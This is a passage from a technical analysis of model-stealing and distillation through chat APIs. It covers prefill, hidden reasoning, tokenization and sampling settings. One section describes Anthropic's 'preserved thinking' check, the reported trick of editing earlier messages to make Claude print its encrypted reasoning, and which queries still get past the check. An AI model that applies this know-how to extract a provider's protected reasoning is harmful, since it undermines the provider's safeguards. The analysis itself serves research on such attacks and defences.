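The unfinished user message matters most for the theorems, because Liu and Moitra's algorithm learns a distribution over whole sequences. If the sequence is a conversation, that includes the user's messages, which a chat API never samples. A copier can sample the model's answers to "What is 91 divided by 7?" but can't learn what probability the model assigns to a user asking it. The copier therefore has to aim for the distribution over replies instead of the distribution over whole conversations.

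Leaving out the special tokens that the copier cannot submit has little effect on the distribution over replies. Suppose the model gives these tokens a total probability of at most 1 in 100 million at each step. By the same matching argument as in Claim 4.3, the omission changes the distribution over 1,000-token replies by at most 1,000 × 0.00000001 = 0.00001. This bound doesn't cover the marker that closes the assistant's turn, which the model writes at the end of nearly every reply. But the copier doesn't need to submit that marker, because nothing follows it, and the response shows when the reply has ended.

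### The price of discarding replies

Without prefill, the copier can still sample from the right conditional distribution by sending the same message repeatedly and keeping only the replies that begin with the wanted prefix h. A reply made of h followed by f has probability Pr[h] × Pr[f | h], and replies beginning with h have total probability Pr[h]. Among the kept replies, f therefore appears with probability Pr[f | h], as the oracle requires.

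The copier must sample 1/Pr[h] replies, on average, to get one that starts with the prefix h. For a prefix of 20 tokens that each have a probability of 0.5, Pr[h] is 0.5^20, so the average is 1,048,576 replies. The number varies a lot, and there is a nearly 40% chance that none of the first million replies will fit.

Estimating a probability of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 1,600 useful replies. The copier can get these from 1,600 requests with prefill, but needs about 1.7 billion requests if it has to discard replies that don't begin with the chosen prefix. Cutting off each reply at its first wrong token reduces the output but not the number of replies the copier has to start. Half the replies go wrong at the first token, so the average reply is about two tokens long instead of 20.

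Waiting for a prefix to appear by chance quickly becomes impractical as the prefix gets longer or less predictable. A particular string of 40 random bits appears on average once in 2^40 replies, or about 1.1 trillion, which would take 35 years at 1,000 replies a second. Ordinary text can be just as unlikely, since 20 tokens with a probability of 0.25 each also have a joint probability of 1 in 2^40.

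All three groups of prefixes in Liu and Moitra's algorithm run into this cost.

When the copier samples a prefix h from the model, the same reply also contains one continuation of it. But the algorithm needs many continuations of the same prefix, and each one after the first takes 1/Pr[h] replies on average.

For an extended prefix, the copier must also wait for the added token to appear. If that token has a probability of 0.001 after the 20-token prefix above, the average wait grows from about a million replies to about a billion. The copier has to wait like this for every token in the vocabulary.

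Spliced prefixes appear in replies even more rarely. If "guilty" follows "The recipe calls for two cups of" once in a billion times, a copier would need a billion replies on average to see it once, even if every reply began with those words.

Discarding replies that don't start with the wanted prefix does work when that prefix is short and likely. For example, when a prefill could not end in a line break, a copier could leave out the line break and keep only the replies that started with one. If the model wrote a line break there 30% of the time, each draw would take a little over three replies on average.

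### Prompt control and reply control

The oracle combines *prompt control*, the ability to choose the text before the assistant's turn, with *reply control*, the ability to choose the first tokens of the reply. A raw completion endpoint does not distinguish between them, chat with prefill provides both, and chat without prefill provides only prompt control. How much a copier loses without reply control depends on which part of the text contains the information it wants.

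In noisy parity, suppose the user types the 40 bits and the model replies with the label. The copier can send the 40 test strings from the original attack as messages, 15 times each, so it still needs 600 requests, or 6,000 with 400 bits. The template adds the same markers to every request, so they don't affect the comparison.

In this version, the copier can build the whole oracle. Suppose an algorithm asks for a continuation of the first ten bits. The copier flips 30 coins for the remaining bits, sends all 40 as a message, and gives the algorithm the 30 coin flips followed by the model's label. The result has exactly the oracle's distribution, because the copier knows that the bits are fair coin flips. The same method works whenever the copier knows the distribution of the user's part of the text or is free to choose it. For example, a copier who cares only about its own collection of prompts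 can draw prompts from the collection and ask the API for the replies.

If the model writes all 41 bits in its reply, whatever the user says, the copier can only wait for the 40 useful strings to appear. Each would appear 15 times, on average, after 15 × 2^40 (about 16 trillion) replies. A copier who can't collect that many replies is back to learning noisy parity from passive samples.

A real model might obey a user who asked it to begin its reply with a certain string of bits. If it then applied its parity rule as usual, the attack would work again, though the copier could not assume that the rule stayed the same, because the request has become part of the prefix. The result for the second version therefore assumes that the user's message does not affect the reply, which is true of the idealised model but not of any commercial one.

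Many commercial uses resemble the first version. A company might send each incoming email to a model and ask for one word, "spam" or "fine". The reply is a single token, so a copier can estimate its distribution for any email by sending that email repeatedly, and never has to use part of a reply as a prefix. The rank condition is also easy to meet. If the model always answers with one of two words, the table of replies has two columns, so its rank is at most 2.

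Long replies resemble the second version. If a model gives each token of its reply to a message a probability of 0.5, a copier that collects a million replies to that message will see any particular 13-token opening about 122 times. That is enough to estimate a next-token probability of 0.20 with a standard error of about 0.04. The copier will see any particular 20-token opening only about once. With a thousand times as many replies, it could estimate probabilities at the same precision only ten tokens further into the reply.

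## Hidden reasoning between the prompt and the answer

Hidden reasoning makes a partial answer harder to continue correctly, because the rest of the answer depends on text that the copier has not seen. This problem would remain even if every provider brought back prefill.

### The answer as an average over reasoning

Let x be the prompt, r one possible reasoning text and y the visible answer. The model draws r with probability P(r | x), then draws y with probability P(y | x, r), and the server returns only y. Since the same answer can follow many reasoning texts, its total probability is a sum over all of them:

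P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) P(y | x, r)

If a model sometimes answers without reasoning, the sum includes a term for an empty r.

Hiding the reasoning r doesn't hurt a copier who wants complete answers. The server samples r given the prompt x, then the answer y given both, so y alone is an exact draw from P(y | x). A copier of the email filter that answers "spam" or "fine" can proceed as before, however long the model reasons about each email.

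The trouble starts when the copier wants to continue a partial answer. Split the answer into an opening a and a remainder b. The conditional sampling oracle for answers has to return b with probability

P(b | x, a) = Σ P(r | x, a) P(b | x, r, a)

The first factor is now P(r | x, a), the probability of the reasoning given both the prompt and the opening. By Bayes' rule, it equals P(r | x) P(a | x, r) / P(a | x), so reasoning that makes the opening more likely gets more weight. But a model generates text forwards, so it draws r from P(r | x) before any of the answer exists.

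Suppose a user asks for two words of holiday advice, and the model's reasoning settles on either a beach holiday or a ski holiday:

| Reasoning | Probability | First word is "Pack" | Second word is "skis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1: beach holiday | 0.9 | 0.1 | never |
| r2: ski holiday | 0.1 | 0.9 | always |

Out of 1,000 replies, about 900 follow r1, and 90 of those begin with "Pack". About 100 follow r2, and 90 of those also begin with "Pack". Half of the 180 replies that begin with "Pack" therefore come from r2, so the true probability of "skis" after "Pack" is 0.5.

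An API might accept "Pack" as the start of the answer, generate fresh reasoning from the prompt alone, and then continue after "Pack". That reasoning would be about skiing only one time in ten, so "skis" would follow with probability 0.1. The total variation distance from the true distribution would be 0.4, or 4,000 times the allowance of 0.0001 per token.

A copier might not notice this error, because a copy built from these continuations would write "Pack" first in 18% of its answers and "skis" second in 10%, as the model does. But it would write "Pack skis" in 1.8% of answers instead of 9%, and "skis" would appear after the wrong first words. The total variation distance between the copy and the model over complete two-word answers is 0.144.

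The error depends on how much the opening reveals about the reasoning. It is at most the total variation distance between P(r | x, a) and P(r | x), which is also 0.4 in this example. If every answer opened with "Sure", whatever the reasoning, continuations sampled after fresh reasoning would have the right distribution.

An unlikely prefix can reveal a great deal about the hidden reasoning behind it. Suppose a model is writing a recipe, and in one reasoning text in a million it plans a courtroom joke. "Guilty" follows "two cups of" half the time if the model has planned the joke, and one time in a billion otherwise. If the answer contains "two cups of guilty", the probability that the model had planned the joke is about 99.8%. Fresh reasoning would include the joke only one time in a million, so nearly every continuation would come from the wrong reasoning. Liu and Moitra's algorithm needs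 many unlikely prefixes like this one.

### Ways to continue a partial answer

A copier could put the opening in the user's message and ask the model to continue it. The reasoning would then take the opening into account, but as part of a new request. The model might infer what the user wants from the word "Pack", or choose the most sensible advice that begins with it, so it would not necessarily plan a ski holiday exactly half the time.

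Where the provider allows it, a copier can turn reasoning off. The hidden reasoning r is then always empty, so there is nothing to average over, and a server that accepted prefill would return true continuations. But they would be continuations of the answers the model gives without reasoning, which follow a different distribution and may be much worse on hard questions. The older Claude 4.5 models accept prefill, but only while reasoning is off.

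Discarding replies that don't begin with the chosen opening still works, because the model generates each reply that begins with "Pack" from its own hidden reasoning. Half of the kept replies come from r2, although the copier never sees it. In the holiday example, the copier needs an average of 5.6 replies for each one it keeps.

Hidden reasoning makes the discarded replies more expensive, though. Stopping a reply at its first wrong token saves little, because by then the model has already finished reasoning. Suppose it writes 2,000 reasoning tokens per reply. The 20-token opening from the previous section, which turns up about once in a million replies, would then take about 2.1 billion reasoning tokens per useful draw. According to its guide *Thinking*, Anthropic charges for these as output even when it returns none of the reasoning.

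Even the provider, which has the model's parameters, would need a lot of computation to offer this oracle. It could draw many reasoning texts from the prompt, weight each by the probability of the opening given that text, and pick one in proportion to the weights. In the holiday example, 1,000 draws would give about 900 beach texts with a weight of 0.1 each and about 100 ski texts with a weight of 0.9 each, so the provider would be equally likely to pick either plan, which is the correct result. For the recipe with "guilty" in it, the provider would need to draw millions of reasoning texts to find one that planned the joke.

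### Copying the answers or the reasoning too

A copier can try to learn the joint distribution of the reasoning and the answer, or the distribution of answers alone. Liu and Moitra's theorem could cover either one, but each needs a different oracle.

In the joint distribution, the reasoning and the answer form one long text. The theorem applies directly if this distribution has low rank and the copier can submit any prefix of the text, including one that ends partway through the reasoning. The averaging problem does not arise because a prefix that reaches into the answer contains all the reasoning. A copier who has learned the joint distribution can also copy the answers by generating both parts and discarding the reasoning, which cannot increase the total variation distance.

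For the answers alone, the theorem needs an oracle that takes a prompt x and an opening a of the answer, and returns a continuation b with probability P(b | x, a). Low rank would not be the obstacle, because if the joint text has rank S and all reasoning texts have the same length, perhaps after padding, then the answers to a given prompt have rank at most S. The row of continuations after an opening is an average of the joint text's rows for that opening with each possible reasoning text, and averaging rows cannot raise the rank.

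The theorem also doesn't require the copier to see everything that influences the text. It covers hidden Markov models, whose states are never revealed, because the oracle returns continuations that already reflect what the visible prefix implies about those states. An API that generates fresh reasoning doesn't account for what the prefix implies about the hidden reasoning.

Answers are also shorter than the reasoning and answer together, so a copier can allow more error per token. By the argument in Claim 4.3, a copier can keep 100-token answers within 0.1 of the model's if the error is at most 0.001 per token. If 2,000 tokens of reasoning come first and the copier wants the whole text within 0.1, the error can be at most about 0.00005 per token.

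But a perfect copy of the answers contains no record of how the model reached them. A model that does no reasoning could produce the same distribution of answers as the model that plans a holiday first, by beginning 18% of its answers with "Pack", following "Pack" with "skis" half the time, and following any other first word with "skis" 1.2% of the time. Someone training a new model to reason would learn nothing about the planning from this copy.

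### What providers return

A server that doesn't store requests after answering them needs to get the earlier reasoning back when the conversation continues. Providers therefore give the client an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back. They sometimes also provide a readable summary.

Anthropic returns the reasoning in "thinking blocks". Each has a signature field that holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. Clients can request readable text, but it is a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. On Claude 5 and later models, the readable text is empty by default. If a client writes its own text into an empty block and sends it back, the server ignores that text and restores the reasoning from the signature.

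According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, each reasoning step always has an encrypted signature and can also have a summary. The Japanese edition, *Gemini が考えています*, adds that the API returns only the final output unless the client turns summaries on.

OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens either, according to an unofficial mirror of its reasoning guide. A client can get summaries of the reasoning and can request encrypted reasoning to send with later turns. The mirror's example uses o4-mini, an older model, so the mirror is weaker evidence about current models than the other two companies' own pages.

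The companies also limit which models can answer without reasoning. Most of the entries below depend on an "effort" or "thinking level" setting, which controls how much the model reasons.

| Provider | Client cannot turn reasoning off | Client can do so within limits | Client can turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5, up to "high" effort; Claude Sonnet 5.5, reasoning before the answer only, up to "high" effort | Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 |
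| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | – | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, down to "minimal" | – |

The OpenAI entries are inferred from the effort levels each model supports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists "low" as the lowest. OpenAI gives the same range for GPT-6.1 Sol but includes "none" for GPT-6.1 Terra. For Gemini's Flash models, Google Cloud describes "minimal" as being as close as possible to no reasoning. Even at that level, the client must send signatures back, or the request fails.

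Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model on their own computer can read every token it generates and start it from any point in its reasoning. A researcher could therefore use such a model to measure how far fresh reasoning distorts the continuation of a partial answer, which outsiders cannot do for a model like Claude Fable 5.2. Some companies also show the reasoning of models they host. According to Bergmann's IBM explainer *What is a reasoning model?*, some models show their reasoning to users while others summarise or hide it.

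Reasoning can also affect later replies in the same conversation. Anthropic's newer models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the prompt, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and some older models keep it only for the current turn. Outside of tool use, the client may leave out earlier reasoning. The model then receives the same visible conversation without that reasoning, and its next reply can have a different distribution. If a client changes the reasoning setting in the middle of a turn, Anthropic's API may also strip thinking blocks or turn reasoning off for that request without returning an error, so a copier cannot assume that the model received everything in the request.

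### Preserved thinking

Encryption stops a client from reading or rewriting the reasoning, but a client could still move an encrypted block into a different conversation. Between August and November 2026, Anthropic blocked this on its newest models with a check it calls preserved thinking.

The check works in four steps:

1. Claude produces a thinking block, and the API returns it with its signature.
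2. The client sends the block back with the next message.
3. The API uses the signature to compare what now comes before the block with what came before it originally. According to Anthropic, this covers the system prompt, the set of tools and every earlier message.
4. If anything has changed, the API rejects the request with an error. If the client has chosen the alternative setting, the API instead removes the affected block and all later ones, and then answers without them.

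A request still passes the check if the client adds new messages at the end or changes settings outside the system prompt, tools and messages, such as the maximum reply length. Editing, reordering or deleting an earlier message invalidates every thinking block that follows it. Each thinking block also records the one before it, so a client can remove thinking blocks from the start of the history but not from the middle.

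Anthropic introduced the check model by model. In the table, "new accounts" are those created on or after 31 August 2026.

| Launch | Models | Accounts under the check by default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | New accounts |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | New accounts |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | New accounts |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | New accounts |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | All accounts |

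It is less clear whether the conversation check covers Claude Mythos 5.1, a restricted model. Anthropic's guide to moving to that model said it did not run the check, but *Thinking* now lists it among the models with preserved thinking. Older accounts using Fable 5.1 can still edit earlier messages; the API records the mismatch and passes the reasoning to the model unless the request asks for enforcement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says every request to Fable 5.2 gets the check, so this is no longer possible with that model.

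Two further rules restrict where a block can be used. Only certain models can read a given model's reasoning, and no other model can read blocks from Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On those two models, and on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a block works only in the account that created it or in a linked account. If a block breaks either rule, the API drops it and answers anyway.

Anthropic says the main check is meant to prevent distillation. According to its *Preserved thinking*, users could edit the conversation before a block to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning. The company calls such edits "a common and publicly documented technique for industrial-scale illicit distillation", but acknowledges that they also have legitimate uses. It applied the check to new accounts first because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. It also says that without the account restriction, a leaked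 transcript could expose private information in the reasoning.

### Which queries the check removes

Suppose x is the conversation so far, including the system prompt, tools and messages. The model produces reasoning r and a visible reply y, and the user then sends a new message u. If the request includes all four, the next reply comes from P(· | x, r, y, u).

With preserved thinking, a copier cannot sample from P(· | x′, r, y, u), where x′ is an edited history and r is the reasoning that the model produced after the original history x. By default the API refuses these prefixes, but an oracle must accept any prefix. With the alternative setting, the API drops r and samples from P(· | x′, y, u), so it fails a different condition, that the reply must depend on everything the copier submitted. The response lists the dropped blocks, so the copier can tell which distribution the reply came from.

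These queries resemble the spliced prefixes in Liu and Moitra's algorithm, with the edited history as the beginning and a complete hidden reasoning text as the continuation. But the algorithm also needs the probability of that reasoning given the edited history, which the API never returned.

Encryption had already ruled out the algorithm's other queries on the joint text. A copier cannot submit the first half of a reasoning text and ask for the rest, or add an arbitrary token to it, because the API accepts only blocks that Claude generated. The stealing guarantee for the joint distribution therefore did not apply even before August 2026. The check mainly makes it harder to collect reasoning samples for ordinary distillation, which does not depend on any theorem.

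The check leaves these queries in place:

- The copier can send any prompt in a new conversation and receive an answer based on fresh reasoning.
- The copier can repeat an unchanged conversation with the same thinking block, as often as the quota allows, and vary only the new message at the end. This gives repeated draws after the same hidden reasoning.
- The copier can edit the history freely if the request includes no thinking blocks from after the edit.

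Preserved thinking doesn't affect a copier who wants only the answers, because a new conversation contains no earlier thinking blocks. They can still collect replies to the same prompt and keep those with the right opening, at the same cost as before the check.

There is little public evidence of how much the check has reduced the copying of reasoning. On 12 October, Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters story. This is the company's own figure, and it credited several measures, including blocking proxy networks, so the figure does not isolate the effect of preserved thinking. Anthropic also reported it four weeks before applying the check to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

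## How tokenization changes the prefix that is sent

With hidden reasoning, the prefix includes text that the copier cannot see. The copier's own text can also reach the model as tokens the copier did not intend, because most APIs leave tokenization to the provider.

### From characters to tokens

Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with a vocabulary of single bytes. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. The developer finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the merged pair as a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times to produce an ordered list of merge rules. To encode a new text, the tokenizer cuts it into chunks, roughly one per word with the preceding space attached, and applies the rules in order inside each chunk.

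A tokenizer always turns the same text into the same tokens, called its canonical encoding, but other token sequences can spell the same text. In the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, "the" is token 1169, but "th" (400) followed by "e" (68) also spells it. The second version never appears in training, but the model still gives it a small probability because the formula that converts logits into probabilities never produces an exact zero.

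Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, list this pair among their examples. Suppose GPT-2 writes it, and a copier wants to know what comes next:

1. The model generates tokens 400 and 68.
2. The server converts them into text and returns "the".
3. The copier sends "the" back as the prefix for the next query.
4. The tokenizer encodes it as the single token 1169.

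The copier wants draws from Pr[f | th, e] but gets draws from Pr[f | the]. The two distributions may be similar. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that models perform fairly well on ordinary tasks when their input has a non-canonical encoding. But a model can answer a question correctly under both encodings even if the two distributions differ by more than the 0.0001 per token that the proof allows.

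Individual non-canonical tokens are rare, and *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) notes that models generate mostly canonical sequences. Over a whole text, however, the small probabilities add up. Vieira and colleagues estimated how much better several models would fit real text if they could write only canonical sequences. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was 1.4 bits per text. By their formula, the gain is −log₂ of the probability that a text sampled from the model is canonical throughout, so that probability is 2^−1.4, or about 38%. Most of the texts this model writes would therefore be tokenized differently when sent back. The estimate rests on 2,000 samples and a test that occasionally misjudges a pair of tokens.

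A second measurement gives a similar rate. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) blocked every next token that would make the sequence non-canonical, and the prediction loss of OLMo2 7B fell by about 0.0002 per byte. At 4.5 bytes per token, the blocked tokens had a total probability of at most about 0.0009 at each step. That upper bound is nine times the allowance of 0.0001 and corresponds to roughly one such token in a 1,000-token text.

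### Prefixes that end in the wrong place

A larger error occurs when the copier's text stops where a token would normally continue. The tokenizer has to end a token there, and that ending affects the model's predictions.

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example "natural language processin". A reader would expect "g" next, but Llama 3.2 1B gives it a probability of only 0.002. The prefix ends with the tokens " process" and "in", whereas " processing" was always one token in training, so the split is evidence that the word is something else.

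A space at the end of the prompt can have the same effect. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2, given "In the kingdom of the blind, the", assigned " one" a probability of 0.98. When a space was added to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, and the most likely continuation began "ills of the world". An oracle over characters would still return "one" about 98% of the time, so the total variation distance between its answers and the server's is close to 1. Anthropic's old rule against prefills that end in whitespace probably prevented this problem for its customers.

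English writers can usually avoid ending a prefix inside a token by stopping after a complete word. That is less reliable in Chinese, where Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fall inside a token for six of the seven tokenizers they examined.

Xu and colleagues then asked models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code, with the first part of the repetition already supplied. Qwen3-32B continued Chinese sentences correctly 94% of the time when the supplied part ended at a token boundary, but only 15% of the time when it ended after a complete word but inside a token. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and Xu and colleagues suspect this is because larger models have learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly. They chose only prompts that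 trigger the problem, so the results show how severe it is when it occurs, but not how often it occurs in ordinary requests.

Chat requests mostly avoid this problem because, as Xu and colleagues point out, special tokens separate the user's message from the reply. It therefore matters little to a copier who only needs to control the prompt. The problem does affect raw completion endpoints and prefill, the two kinds of access that come closest to the oracle.

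### Backing up and covering the prefix

The simplest remedy, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model generate a replacement that begins with the removed characters. For the proverb, it removes the space and lets the model generate " one".

Removing one token does not always fix the prefix. GPT-2 encodes "Hello, worl" as "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Token healing removes the "l" and requires a next token that starts with "l". The most likely such token is "l" itself, which restores the original tokens, and the model writes "Hello, worlwide".

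Vieira and colleagues define the correct distribution as the model's distribution over complete token sequences, restricted to those whose text begins with the copier's characters. Discarding replies that don't begin with those characters gives samples from exactly this distribution, so that method handles tokenization correctly, but it is still as expensive as before.

A provider can get the same result with far less computation. It lists the token sequences that spell out the whole prefix, allowing only the last token to run past the prefix's end, and samples one in proportion to its probability. For "Hello, worl", the sequence ending in " world" has 98.2% of the total probability and the one ending in " worldwide" has 0.7%. The model then continues from the sampled sequence as usual.

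The number of covering sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the prefix. Hayase and colleagues keep only the canonical ones, which differ only near the end. Their method, ByteSampler, needed an average of 24.2 tokens of computation for a 100-character prefix, compared with 23.5 with no correction. The table compares the remedies on Hayase and colleagues' next-character prediction test and Xu and colleagues' repetition test.

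| Method | Next character, English (OLMo2-1B) | Next character, Chinese (Qwen3-1.7B) | Repeating code (Qwen3-32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29% | 33% | 5% |
| Token healing | 72% | 49% | 94% |
| ByteSampler | 82% | 53% | 100% |

Both remedies have to run where the model's probabilities are available, which for a private model means on the provider's servers.

### Extended prefixes that text cannot express

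Liu and Moitra's algorithm appends each token in the vocabulary to each spanning prefix. With a text-only API, the copier can submit only the extended prefixes that are canonical. Hayase and colleagues identify these using the rule that, under byte-pair encoding, a token sequence is canonical if and only if every pair of neighbouring tokens is. If the spanning prefix is already canonical, the copier has to check only whether its last token and the added token form a canonical pair.

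These GPT-2 examples come from Vieira and colleagues' work on canonical encodings:

| Prefix ends in | Added token | Text sent | Tokens the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "th" | "x" | thx | "th", "x" |
| "th" | "e" | the | "the" |
| "tha" | "n" | than | "than" |
| "Th" | "ing" | Thing | "T", "hing" |

Only the first prefix arrives unchanged. In the second and third, two tokens merge into one. This also causes a problem for the algorithm, which compares prefixes with the same number of tokens. In the last row, the number of tokens stays the same, but a token boundary moves.

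Splitting text into chunks adds exceptions to the pairwise rule. When "Hi," is followed by two line breaks and "I", GPT-2 encodes each line break as a separate token. If the text stops just before the "I", the tokenizer merges the line breaks into one token. A copier therefore can't ask what follows "Hi," and two separate line-break tokens, even though that sequence occurs in normal training text.

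Some tokens also contain only part of a character, such as the first two bytes of a Chinese character. An ordinary text field holds whole characters, so it cannot hold a prefix that ends partway through one.

How much the missing prefixes matter depends on how often the model would write them, because the copy uses the row for an extended prefix only after writing the added token. If the model gave all non-canonical tokens a probability of exactly zero, the copier could leave their rows out without changing the copy's distribution. At a probability of 0.0009 per token, leaving them out could change the distribution over 1,000-token sequences by as much as 0.6. The distribution over texts would change less, because the copy could spell many of the same texts with canonical tokens.

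### Running the theorem over bytes

The copier could avoid tokens by treating the text as a sequence of bytes and learning which byte comes next, since Liu and Moitra's theorem works for any alphabet. The alphabet then has 256 symbols, plus one to pad shorter texts to a fixed length. At 4.5 bytes per token, a 1,000-token text becomes about 4,500 bytes.

Using bytes instead of tokens reduces the number of extended prefixes. For every spanning prefix kept at each position, the copier needs a total of about 152 million extended prefixes over 1,000 positions with Qwen's 151,643 tokens, compared with about 1.2 million over 4,500 positions with bytes.

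Text is longer in bytes than in tokens, so the accuracy requirement is stricter. For an overall distance of 0.1, the allowed error falls from 0.0001 per token to about 0.00002 per byte. The requirement tightens more in the full theorem, whose internal accuracy parameter has to fall from 10^−50 to about 3 × 10^−57. In the proof's arithmetic, this outweighs the gain from the smaller alphabet.

Converting tokens to bytes may also raise the rank. After "Hello worl", the model may have chosen " world" or " worldwide", which leaves "d" or "dwide" still to come. The rest of the text depends on that choice, so a summary of the prefix has to track the possible leftovers in addition to what it tracked for tokens. If the token distribution has rank S, texts have T tokens, and there are W possible leftovers, the byte distribution has rank at most S × T × W. This bound follows from the definition of rank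 and isn't part of Liu and Moitra's theorem. It keeps the number of queries polynomial, but W can be in the hundreds of thousands for a large vocabulary, so in the worst case the conversion adds far more queries than it saves.

For byte-level prefixes to be exact, the API would have to:

- accept any string of bytes, including one that stops partway through a character;
- choose among the token sequences that cover the string in proportion to the model's probabilities, instead of using only the tokenizer's encoding;
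- return the rest of the last covering token along with everything after it;
- treat non-canonical sequences the same way when it reads a prefix and when it generates text.

ByteSampler alone doesn't meet the last condition, because it excludes non-canonical encodings of the prefix but still lets the model generate non-canonical tokens afterwards. A provider could fix this by blocking such tokens during generation, which Vieira and colleagues found adds very little computation. The copier would then have an exact oracle for the slightly altered model that every customer of that API would be using.

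The boundary correction had almost no effect on speed in Hayase and colleagues' test with Llama 3.1 8B, where generating 512 bytes took 2.84 seconds with it and 2.85 seconds without it. Xu and colleagues recommend that providers adopt such corrections, which would help programmers who ask for a completion in the middle of a variable name. They would also bring a raw completion endpoint closer to a true conditional sampling oracle.

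### Sending token numbers directly

An API that accepts token numbers avoids this problem in the request, because the copier can submit 400 followed by 68 and the model receives exactly those tokens. Among the largest providers, only OpenAI's raw completion endpoint is documented as accepting them, and its models are now retired. Servers for open-weight models often imitate that endpoint, so they may accept token numbers too, though a host can leave the option out. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can supply token numbers directly.

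Token numbers are useful only to a copier who knows the vocabulary, and a provider can change the vocabulary with any release. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Haiku 5.5 has a tokenizer that produces more tokens for the same text. A copier who had chosen prefixes to suit Haiku 4.5's token boundaries would have to choose new ones.

The copier also needs to know which tokens the reply contains. Claim 4.1 relies on counting how often each token comes first, and a returned "the" could begin with token 1169 or token 400. Limiting each reply to one token would remove most of this ambiguity, but not when the token holds only part of a character.

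## Temperature, top-p and reported probabilities

Two common settings, temperature and top-p truncation, change the model's probabilities before the server picks the next token. A copier who counts replies therefore estimates the changed probabilities, which may be far from the model's own.

### The formulas

Let p_i be the probability that the model gives to token i. At temperature τ, the server samples token i with probability

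q_i = p_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j p_j^(1/τ)

Sampling at temperature τ is the same as dividing every logit by τ before converting the logits into probabilities. Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

For top-p truncation, the server sorts the tokens from most to least likely, keeps them from the top until their total probability K reaches the chosen p, and discards the rest. It then rescales what is left:

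q_i = p_i / K for a kept token, and 0 for every other token

Suppose that only four tokens can follow "The recipe calls for two cups of":

| Token | Model | Temperature 1/2 | Temperature 2 | Top-p of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flour | 0.70 | 0.884 | 0.511 | 0.737 |
| sugar | 0.25 | 0.113 | 0.306 | 0.263 |
| milk | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.122 | 0 |
| rice | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.061 | 0 |
| Distance from the model | 0 | 0.184 | 0.189 | 0.050 |

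A top-p of 0.9 cuts only 5% of the probability here, because "flour" alone is below 0.9 and adding "sugar" brings the total to 0.95. The total variation distance between the original and truncated distributions always equals the total probability of the tokens the server cut.

To sample from the model's own distribution, the server must use a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, with no limit on the number of candidate tokens. Any other adjustments must also be off, including the penalties OpenAI documents for repeated tokens and its "logit bias", which adds a number to the logit of any token the client names. Even a temperature of 0.9 would raise the probability of "flour" from 0.700 to 0.730, an error about 300 times the allowance of 0.0001 per token.

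### What truncation removes

If the server cuts 5% of the probability at each of 100 steps, a 100-token text sampled from the full model has a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of containing only tokens the server keeps. For a text from the truncated server, that probability is 1. The difference, about 0.994, is the total variation distance between the two distributions, because truncation doesn't lower the probability of any text the server can still produce.

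More draws don't reveal the probabilities of the tokens that truncation removes. A model that gave "milk" 0.01 and "rice" 0.04, or split the missing 5% among a thousand other tokens, would produce the same distribution of replies under truncation as the one in the table. The copier also can't tell how much probability is missing. The replies show that "flour" is 2.8 times as likely as "sugar", but the two might add up to 0.92 or 0.98 in the model.

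A copier could aim to copy the truncated distribution, since that is what customers get. The copier can still sample after unlikely prefixes, because truncation restricts only the server's output. But both truncation and temperature changes can raise the distribution's rank.

### How the settings change the rank

If a model's next-token probabilities are always a mixture of two fixed distributions, u and v, and the prefix determines only the weight a, then token i has probability a·u_i + (1−a)·v_i. Every row of the table is a combination of u and v, so the table has rank 2.

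At temperature 1/2, the server squares each entry and rescales the row. Rescaling a row doesn't affect the rank, but squaring does:

(a·u_i + (1−a)·v_i)² = a²·u_i² + 2a(1−a)·u_i·v_i + (1−a)²·v_i²

Each new row combines three fixed rows, with entries u_i², u_i·v_i and v_i². Dividing column i by v_i² turns these entries into r_i², r_i and 1, where r_i = u_i/v_i. If some nontrivial combination of the three rows were zero for every token, every r_i would solve the same quadratic equation. A quadratic has at most two solutions, so three tokens with different ratios make the three rows independent. The rank is then 3, as long as the prefixes give at least three different values of a.

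At temperature 1/k, the server raises each entry to the power k, which produces k + 1 fixed rows. The rank can therefore reach k + 1, or 11 at a temperature of 0.1.

The table below shows a three-token example, with u in the first row and v in the last.

| Weight a | Model | Temperature 1/2 | Top-p of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.783, 0.196, 0.022 | 0.667, 0.333, 0 |
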